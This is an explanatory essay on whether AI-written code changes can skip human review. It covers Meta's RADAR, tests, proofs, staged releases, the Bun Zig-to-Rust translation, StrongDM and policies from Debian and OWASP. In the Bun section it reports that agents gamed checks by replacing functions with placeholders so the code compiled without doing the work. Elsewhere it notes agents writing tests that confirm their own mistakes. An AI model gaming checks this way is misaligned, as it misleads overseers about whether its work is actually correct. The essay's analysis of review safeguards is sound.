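Meta has used an automated system to approve code changes. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, reports that the system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The merged changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. The system sends riskier changes to people, which could explain most of that gap.

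## Which checks could replace reading every line?

To approve changes automatically, Meta has to know which ones are safe to leave unread. A team can also rely on tests, mathematical proof, or releasing a new version to a few users first. A person still has to read something with all of these methods, though it may be much shorter than the code.

### Choosing what to read

Suppose a reviewer has one hour for 1,000 changed lines and can either read them all quickly or read 200 carefully. The team can compare these options by estimating expected harm, which is the chance of each fault multiplied by the damage it would do. If quick reading catches 30% of faults, regardless of severity, it removes 30% of the expected harm. If careful reading catches 70%, and the riskiest fifth of the code carries 60% of the harm, reading that fifth carefully removes 42% (0.7 × 0.6). Carefully reading a random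 fifth, which carries about 20% of the harm, removes only about 14%.

| Share of the harm in the fifth that the reviewer reads | Harm removed by careful reading |
|---|---|
| 20% (random choice) | 14% |
| 43% | 30%, the same as skimming everything |
| 60% | 42% |
| 80% | 56% |

These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if the risk ranking is poor. It also disappears if careful reading catches only half the faults, because half of 60% is 30%. The programmers Kemerer and Paulk studied caught just over half of the defects in their own code when they reviewed 200 lines an hour or less, so a team may not reach 70%.

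Meta has published figures on how well it can rank changes. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained models on past changes to predict which new ones would cause a severe fault that affects users. They then calculated how many of those faults Meta would stop by holding back the changes with the highest scores:

| Changes held back | Random choice | Meta's existing statistical model | Language models |
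|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Once a faulty change is held back, someone still has to find the fault. If reviewers carefully read the riskiest tenth of changes and caught 70% of the faults in them, they would stop about 30% of the severe faults using the language models' ranking and 20% using the older model's.

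The riskiest tenth of the changes may also take much more than a tenth of the reading time. A long change has more places for a fault, so high-risk changes are probably longer than average. In the 1,000-line example, reading that tenth at 200 lines an hour would take 30 minutes if it contained 100 lines, but 100 minutes if it contained a third of the code. A team with limited time should therefore rank changes by expected harm per line.

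A risk score is also limited by gaps in the incident records used to build it. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar project at Prime Video, Amazon's video service, where about 5% of the changes that reached production led to a recorded incident. The researchers started with 377 incident reports and kept only the risky changes they could confidently link to one, which left 149 among 2,980 changes in total. A model trained this way learns to recognize changes like those linked to incidents. It might rank the shop's wrong delivery charge as safe, because that change would never have caused an incident.

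Random sampling can partly fill this gap by helping a team estimate how many faults remain in the code nobody reads, though it is a poor way to remove them. Suppose someone carefully reads 100 low-risk changes chosen at random and finds no serious fault. If that reader catches 70% of serious faults, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 4% of such changes contain a serious fault. A sample of this size is little help with rare disasters. If one change in 1,000 would cause a disaster, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes no such change.

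Size limits are the crudest way to choose which changes can skip human review. A team might exempt only changes under 50 lines, since a short change has fewer places for a fault. But the delivery mistake was in a single line, as are many errors in prices, permissions and settings. An agent can also split a risky change into several short ones that each look harmless.

### Meta's layers of checks

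*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company combines its risk score with other checks. Its system, RADAR, first applies fixed rules, such as excluding code covered by financial-reporting law. The change then needs a low enough risk score. For changes written by people, the default limit is the safest 5%. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI tools and the safest 50% for approved AI tasks with a good record. The looser limits for AI make more sense given the tasks involved, such as deleting unused code.

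Next, a language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. A recurring task run by Meta's coding agent must also go 60 days without causing an incident before it can skip human review. Daily caps limit how many changes each task can merge, so that one bad set of instructions can't spread through the code unchecked. Approved AI changes also wait for a set time before merging, during which a person can still reject them.

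Programmers reverted the changes RADAR selected at a third of the rate of other changes, a much smaller gap than the fiftyfold difference in incident rates. This suggests that many of the selected changes were unlikely to cause an incident even if they were wrong. Adams and colleagues also report that safety did not decline when Meta relaxed a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they give only one incident rate for the whole period, so the rate could have risen after Meta relaxed the limit.

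Experts at Meta examined the incidents that occurred and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is brief and awkwardly worded. If so, skipping human review did little harm on these changes, but that conclusion wouldn't apply to riskier code.

Teams without a trained model can sort changes by type. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, suggests merging routine updates to outside libraries automatically, spot-checking reorganised code and reserving careful review for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to undo. His company sells merge automation, and his plan assumes that a team's tests are good enough to replace the first reviewer.

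### Tests that run the code

Running a program avoids the difficulty of predicting its behaviour by reading. Three common kinds of test need different information about what the right behaviour is:

| Kind of test | How it works | What a person still has to read | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | Compares the program's answers with known answers for chosen cases | The cases and their answers | Those in cases nobody chose |
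| Property-based test | Generates many inputs and checks that a general rule always holds | The rule and the range of inputs | Those the rule allows, or that the inputs never trigger |
| Comparison with an existing program | Gives both programs the same inputs and looks for differences | The differences, to decide which are intended | Those the old program also has |

Example tests with orders of 40 and 60 euros would pass despite the faulty delivery charge. A property-based test could check the rule that a larger order never costs more to deliver, but the faulty code satisfies that rule. A better rule is that delivery is free on every order of at least 50 euros. However, a tool that picks totals at random between 0 and 100 euros, to the nearest cent, has only about a 1% chance of trying exactly 50 euros in 100 attempts. Testers therefore direct such tools towards boundaries. If the shop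 moved to a new program, comparing its results with the old one's would not reveal the fault if both programs contained it.

A team can check its tests by deliberately adding faults to the code and seeing whether any test fails, a method called mutation testing. For example, if the team changes "at least 50" to "greater than 50" and every test still passes, then no test checks an order of exactly 50. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks recommends mutation testing, along with writing tests before the code so that they serve as instructions for the AI agent. This recommendation, like the rest of the consultancy's advice on replacing line-by-line review, is an opinion, with no data on how many faults it would prevent.

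Tests are less reliable when the model that wrote the code also wrote them. In the earlier example, the agent applied the 50-euro free-delivery threshold before discounts instead of after. For a 55-euro basket with a 10-euro discount, its code would wrongly make delivery free. Its test would pass because it was based on the same misunderstanding, and so would any further tests based on it. The consultancy Scott Logic warns that AI can write thorough-looking tests that confirm its own flawed logic, although it doesn't measure how often this happens.

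The test can catch the mistake if someone else works out the expected answer from the shop's promise. That person doesn't have to read the code, but does have to know what the promise meant. An older test suite can also help, because people wrote down the expected behaviour before the agent started.

### Translating Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, Claude agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He wanted a language whose compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) would reject many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

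Up to 64 agents working at once translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. The change Sumner merged added more than a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need over 5,000 hours to read it, or about two and a half working years. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the translation.

Bun's existing tests made this possible. They were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run of the translated program, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the change after every test had passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor, and after confirming that none had been skipped.

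Sumner still read much of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side. He also spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Two AI reviewers checked each piece of code. Sumner also had to stop agents from passing checks without doing the work. For example, when he asked them to get the program to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with placeholders.

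By 8 July, Bun's developers knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, and had fixed them all. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests had evidently never stored that many, but some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. In another, the code that updated a list was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds. The update still ran in debug builds, so the bug appeared only in release builds.

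After the merge, a random-testing tool ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on unusual inputs 100 billion times. It found more faults, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. The 1.4 million checks had missed these faults, although some may have been in the Zig version too.

The first stable release in Rust came out on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for at least eight things that had worked before version 1.4.0. Some web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less had stopped too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. The notes don't identify which faults came from the translation, and it may not have caused all or even most of them, because version 1.4.0 also contained many new features and other changes.

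The old version had faults too, and Sumner counted 128 that the new version fixed. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, compared the two and found that a serious memory leak in the old version didn't occur in the new one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. This confirmed that the translated Bun was in wide use, but didn't show that it was free of faults.

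Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, argues in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a rewrite like Bun's needs an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code. It also needs an old program that already behaves mostly as intended. An agent adding a new feature has no earlier version to match, so someone first has to decide what the feature should do.

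### Mathematical proof

Tests can cover only some of the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or a language model writes a proof that the code meets it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. If that checker is sound, it will reject a wrong proof, whoever wrote it. A person therefore has to read the specification, but not the proof or most of the code.

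The specification can be wrong even when it looks obvious. A programmer might specify a sorting function by requiring every item in the output to be no larger than the next:

```text
for every i < j:  output[i] <= output[j]
```

This program meets that requirement, whatever list it receives:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list contains no items in the wrong order, so a checker would rightly accept a proof that the function meets its specification. Adding conditions one at a time excludes some wrong programs but leaves others, as the list 3, 1, 3 illustrates:

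| What the specification requires | A wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It also contains each value as often as the input does | None |

Only the last version forces the answer to be 1, 3, 3, and sorting is one of the easiest functions to specify. A specification for the delivery charge would have to state whether the threshold applies before or after discounts, and no proof can establish which the shop promised. If a model writes both the code and the specification, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in both, just as it can when it writes the tests.

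Proving properties of code used to take too much work for most software. Experts have done it for whole systems, including a compiler and the core of an operating system, but it took them years. Language models can now write some proofs, at least for small functions with clear specifications, which could reduce the work. People still have to decide what the code should do and which assumptions about the hardware and other software are safe.

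Bun is a large project that uses a much narrower guarantee. Rust's compiler checks safe code for certain errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. But programmers can mark parts of the code as "unsafe", and the compiler can't catch all of these errors there. Sumner reports that about 4% of Bun's Rust code was unsafe in July, often because Bun has to call libraries written in C or C++. One of the AI reviewers found code that had compiled but would release some memory while one of those libraries was still using it.

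The guarantee also doesn't cover whether Bun gives the right answer. All 19 known translation faults were in code the compiler had accepted. A full specification of Bun's behaviour could in principle exclude such faults, but it would be very long, and people would have to check it.

### Releasing a little at a time

A company can also limit the damage from faults that its other checks miss by releasing software in stages. It first gives the new version to a small share of users, a step often called a canary release. It watches for problems, then expands the release or goes back to the old version. Adams and colleagues report that Meta uses staged releases and that its engineers monitor the results so they can withdraw a bad change quickly.

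Suppose the online shop takes 100,000 orders a day, and one in 500 comes to exactly 50 euros. The faulty delivery charge would affect 200 customers a day in a full release, but two a day in a release to 1% of customers. If the shop noticed the fault after two days, the smaller release would have overcharged four customers instead of 400.

But the smaller release makes the fault harder to notice. Most monitoring tools track crashes, error messages and slow responses, and an overcharged order produces none of these. If one overcharged customer in 50 complains, the full release leads to about four complaints a day, while the release to 1% leads to one every 25 days. A team that expands the release after a week without complaints would probably still have the fault.

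People therefore have to choose what to monitor and for how long. To catch the delivery fault, they would need to compare the charges with the shop's promise. The old version of Bun leaked about 3 MB of memory each time it built a certain test project. That would be easy to miss after ten builds, but after 2,000 the program was using 6.7 GB. Other faults appear only at the end of a month or during the Christmas rush.

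*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day. The company used to block all changes at its busiest times, such as the holiday season. It now scores individual changes to balance risk against lost working time. Changes go through automatic tests, code review and canary releases, yet a small fraction still cause severe failures. The study attributes these failures to subtle interactions, incomplete checks and wrong settings.

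Going back to the old version also doesn't reverse everything the new one did. The shop can refund a delivery charge, but it can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. If the new version deleted customer records, the shop needs a backup. If it saved orders in a new format, the old version may not be able to read them, so going back can itself fail. A staged release exposes fewer people to such faults but doesn't reduce the harm to each person affected. A team that can read only some changes carefully before release therefore has strong reason to choose those that delete data, send payments or control access to private information.

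### Software built without human review

Some companies have gone much further than skipping review for safe changes. At StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, people neither write nor review the code. They describe what a program should do, the situations it must handle and the limits it must respect, and agents write the code and revise it until it passes the company's checks.

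*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team that checks its code against scenarios, which are descriptions of a user trying to get something done. The team often stores these where the coding agents can't see them, which makes it harder for an agent to write code that passes the test without solving the problem. A language model then estimates what share of the attempts would satisfy the user. That estimate can be wrong in the same ways as an AI code review.

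The product has to work with services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team had agents build imitations of them. StrongDM's *Techniques* explains that the imitations copy the services' visible behaviour and let the team repeat tests under identical conditions, at volumes the real services wouldn't allow. The team can also test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real service. But if an agent misunderstood how Slack handles a removed user, the imitation could contain the same mistake as the product, and every scenario would pass.

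StrongDM has a partial defence against this. The developer who created the imitations said on a programmers' forum that he required them to work with the popular public software libraries that programs use to connect to the real services. Those libraries provide evidence from outside the team's own agents, although they may not test every unusual case.

The approach is also expensive. StrongDM suggested that teams spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use. Willison put this at $20,000 a month per engineer and said the method would interest him far less at that price. For a company with few engineers and a lot of code to check, it might still cost less than hiring reviewers.

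OpenAI has described a similar experiment, in which its Codex agents wrote all the code for an internal product and human review of pull requests was optional. Like StrongDM, OpenAI is describing its own work, and it sells the agents it used.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of StrongDM's account. Willison visited in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests, three months after the three-person team formed. He saw working demonstrations of the coding system, the imitation services and simulated users running through scenarios. He did not audit the code or measure how many faults reached customers. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the imitation services behind that test. It adds that this makes it hard to say who is responsible for a failure.

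StrongDM has published some of its work. Anyone can inspect the roughly 32,000 lines of code in its system for storing records of AI conversations. For its coding agent, StrongDM released only three documents describing what the program should do, and readers have to ask their own agent to write the code.

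## Should a person have to approve every change?

StrongDM has stopped asking people to approve its code, and Meta lets some low-risk changes through without a human reviewer. Whether other companies should do the same depends on how many faults their reviewers catch, who is responsible when a change goes wrong, and who understands the code well enough to fix it.

### The case for dropping the rule

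In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents can now do everything teams want from review, faster and more cheaply than people can. He also argues that mandatory human approval gives false assurance. A busy reviewer who approves an agent's change because the code looks right and the tests pass may miss a subtle error. The team then believes that a second person has checked the change, and may take less care with its other checks.

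The rule also delays safe changes and leaves reviewers less time for risky ones. Suppose a team has ten hours a week for review and submits 90 safe changes and 10 risky ones. If reviewers spend five minutes on each safe change, they have 15 minutes left for each risky one. Skipping the safe changes would give them an hour for each risky one.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code that a named person must be legally responsible for. He also sees a role for people where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The delivery charge could easily be such a case, but a one-line correction to it looks routine, so a team might not realise that it is one of the exceptions.

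Monperrus's paper contains no new experiment, and some of its evidence is weak. Agents' success at fixing problems that someone has described doesn't show that they notice problems nobody has described. He calls AI reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but they can take several minutes and find different faults on a second reading. He also suggests using several models to catch what one misses, but this helped little in Yang and colleagues' tests. He supports his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code with a paper from 2015, long before coding agents existed.

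In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes working without reading any code. He writes down what users should be able to do, has agents build it, and then tests the finished program himself. For a service that supplies live American football scores, he would check that the scores match the game, that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds, and that no passwords leak. Agents write the tests, and several models review the code. One gets only the changed lines, another the whole repository, and another only the requirements.

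Martin doesn't claim this is safe. He accepts a little more downtime in exchange for speed, and says he hasn't fully solved the problem of keeping the requirements accurate at this pace. He is describing his own work, so his experience is weak evidence about how this would go for a team whose members have to maintain one another's code.

Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, adds that splitting up a huge change doesn't necessarily make approval meaningful. Someone could read a 40,000-line change as 4,000 tiny ones, approve each one and never ask whether the whole change was a good idea. He would rely on automatic checks before release, and his employer, Octopus Deploy, sells tools for them. Part of his evidence is Faros's doubtful figure for incidents per pull request.

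### Who answers for a change?

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) argues that teams should keep human sign-off because a person has to take responsibility for what the team releases. He asks how an on-call engineer will fix code at two in the morning if its author can't explain it. He is less strict with people who work alone, provided they test thoroughly. Some developers surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code because their companies could be legally liable for it.

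People may also write more carefully when they know a colleague will read their work. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers and then ran four focus groups of five or six people. Each group reviewed code together for an hour, then with a language model for another hour. The engineers felt accountable for their code because of personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. Once colleagues began reviewing it, the group took on some of that responsibility. This process broke down with the model, and Alami and colleagues concluded that a person cannot be accountable to a language model.

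A later study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami and colleagues, 2025), found that engineers who used a model's advice still felt responsible to their own standards, but not to their colleagues. This suggests that replacing human reviewers could make authors less careful. But the evidence comes from interviews and simulated reviews, and doesn't show how many more defects authors would leave in their code. If authors are careful because they expect a colleague to read their work, a company might keep much of the benefit by having people read a random fifth of changes, though none of these studies tested that.

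A record of approval may not help much in establishing who is responsible after a failure. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined 121 items of documentation and legal terms covering four coding agents, and found nothing that records whether users did the checking that the terms make them responsible for. Cursor's terms, for example, hold users responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions, but Cursor also offers a product that evaluates pull requests and approves those below a risk threshold the user sets. The approval looks the same whether a person or the software made the judgement.

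The terms also vary between customers. GitHub tells individual users to review, test and validate AI output, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents that apply to its business customers. They studied what companies publish, so their results don't show how carefully users check code in practice.

Requiring a person to approve every change can also put the blame for a failure on someone who had little chance of preventing it. Researchers call this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* gives the example of a developer who approves a confidently worded but misleading AI security report without checking it. If a break-in followed, it would be hard to say who was liable. The paper still leaves the final decision to merge with people.

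Accountability is more than blame only if somebody has the authority to reject the change and the time to examine it. That person could be the developer who asked an agent to write the code, so accountability doesn't by itself require a second person. It also doesn't require the same process for every change. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that the change's author first work through a model's comments. A named person then decides whether the change is important or complex enough to need a human reviewer as well.

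### What a team stops knowing

If the shop's checkout fails, the engineer on call needs to know roughly how its parts fit together to tell where to look. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term cognitive debt for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Programmers who write code themselves have to work out how at least part of it behaves, even if the result is messy, but someone who accepts an agent's code can skip that work.

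Developers can lose their understanding of the code without noticing while the software still works. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), one practitioner described getting lost in their own projects after accepting AI-written features without review. The study argues that reviewers will notice missing understanding only if they ask about the code author's reasoning and assumptions as well as what the code does. A reviewer who approves a change after a glance therefore learns little about it and won't find out if its author doesn't understand it.

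People may also lose skill, although the evidence is less direct. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported less reflection and critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which people who delegate tasks become worse at doing them alone, and so delegate more. But less reflective students may have been more willing to use AI in the first place, and a student survey can't show what happens to experienced reviewers.

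Opponents of universal approval have partial answers to this. Monperrus suggests that agents write an explanation of each change when it merges, and Martin points out that the tool that made a bug can often fix it. Either could help the engineer on call, but someone still has to recognise a wrong explanation or a repair that makes things worse, which is hard for someone who has never worked with the code. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and would need pair programming or mentoring to make up for them.

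These arguments support reading and discussing code, which a team can do without requiring approval. Two colleagues could learn as much from going through a change the day after it merged as from reviewing it beforehand. But people tend to postpone work that isn't blocking anything. A team might therefore keep mandatory approval mainly to make sure people read the code, though this works only if reviewers have time to read it.

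### What written rules require

In August 2026, Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, voted on eight proposals about AI. Under the winning proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI-written material before they include it. They are encouraged, but not required, to disclose their use of AI. In head-to-head counts, this proposal beat a ban on AI-assisted contributions by 287 votes to 115. It also beat, by 203 to 148, a proposal that contributors should be ready to justify their changes and should disclose substantial AI use.

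The resolution makes contributors responsible for their own work but doesn't add a requirement that anyone else approve it. Debian contributors have to understand the material themselves, so an AI reviewer could help them but couldn't meet that requirement for them.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, goes further. It tells teams to require a developer's approval before merging any AI-generated code, where approval means that the developer has reviewed and understood the change. It also tells reviewers to look at every file in an agent's pull request, because agents often alter files unrelated to the task. The guidance explicitly rejects AI approval as a substitute, but it doesn't clearly require the approver to be someone other than the developer who instructed the agent.

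The same group, OWASP, also publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a voluntary standard with requirements that an auditor can check. It has three levels, from basic controls for every system to strict ones for uses such as critical infrastructure. At the first level, Appendix C requires human review of all AI-generated code and forbids agents to approve or merge code they generated. At the third level, companies must also separate the duties of generating, reviewing, approving and deploying AI-written changes.

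| Rule | Does a person have to read the code? | Who has to approve it? | Could an AI reviewer satisfy the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's resolution | Yes, the contributor | It adds no separate approval | No |
| OWASP's cheat sheet | Yes, every file | A developer, possibly the one who instructed the agent | No |
| Appendix C of the AISVS | Yes | Not the agent that wrote it | It could perhaps approve, but a person must review |

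Separation of duties prevents one party from both making and accepting a change, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understands the change. If Appendix C only banned self-approval, a company could comply by having one AI agent approve another's code. The appendix also requires human review, which rules that out, but it doesn't define how thorough the review must be.

The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Farrag and Saber found nothing in that classification that covers coding agents, so the requirement doesn't automatically apply to the agents' pull requests.

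### When contributors outnumber maintainers

A company can hire more reviewers or tell its developers to submit less code. Open-source maintainers have less control because anyone can send them a change. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml refused a 13,000-line pull request written by AI. According to Osmani, nobody had time to review that much code, and the maintainers found AI-written code more taxing to review than code written by people, though the code in the request wasn't necessarily bad.

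At 200 to 500 lines an hour, one careful reading of the change would have taken 26 to 65 hours. Refusing it protected OCaml from code that nobody had checked, but the project may have lost a useful feature. A rule requiring human approval can work as intended and still keep out useful work, because maintainers have to turn away changes they can't judge.

Security reports cause a similar problem. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program curl, closed a six-year-old scheme that paid people for reporting security flaws. *AI太会写代码，人类已经审不过来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, attributes this to a flood of poor AI-written submissions. A maintainer has to investigate a false report before rejecting it, even if it took only a minute to generate. Ending the payments removes one reason to send such reports but doesn't make them quicker to check.

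Better AI doesn't solve this either. Bristowe reports that Stenberg now considers many AI-generated contributions good, but that they arrive faster than his team can review them. Suppose a project receives 100 contributions a week and its maintainers can review 20. If one in ten is good, they will accept about two a week. If all are good, they will accept 20 and leave 80 good ones unreviewed.

Some projects limit what reaches their reviewers. Huxiu reports that Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, banned AI-generated contributions and introduced a system in which trusted people vouch for others. These rules save maintainers time but make it harder for capable newcomers to get started. Debian asks people to discuss large-scale or automated changes before submitting them, so maintainers can reject an unwanted idea before anyone reads the code.

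Debian's losing proposals expressed more concern about reviewers. One would have banned AI-assisted contributions, partly because reviewing them could burn out maintainers. Its supporters also feared that newcomers who depend on AI wouldn't learn enough to replace maintainers who leave. Another, which drew on the policies of the programming projects GCC and Rust, would have let contributors use AI for research but not submit its output. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* criticises the winning text for relying on human review, which is one of the first things people cut back when there is more code. Debian's rule requires contributors to review their own submissions, which should spare maintainers some poor ones but gives them no extra time to review the rest.

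### What should an approver understand?

To approve the delivery change, a person should be able to say what happens to an order of exactly 50 euros and to a 55-euro basket with a 10-euro discount, and whether those results match the shop's promise. They don't need to recite the code. If they are relying on tests, they should know who worked out the expected answers.

Reviewers also need to know what would happen if they were wrong. For a misspelled label, it may be enough to know that someone can correct it later. Before approving a change that deletes customer records, a reviewer should find out whether there is a backup and whether anyone has tried restoring from it. How much a reviewer needs to know depends more on the possible harm than on the number of lines changed.

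Authors can make a change easier to review. Osmani asks them to state what the change is for, what evidence shows that it works, how risky it is, which parts AI wrote and where the reviewer should concentrate. Approvers could add a sentence about what they checked themselves and what they left to tests or an AI reviewer. An engineer investigating a failure would learn much more from that sentence than from a bare approval.

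A written note doesn't prove that the approver understood the change, since a language model can write the note too. A team could occasionally ask approvers to explain a recent change without looking at the summary. If they often can't, requiring more approvals won't help. The team should give them more time or require approval for fewer changes. It should also name someone to be accountable for the decision about which changes don't need approval.
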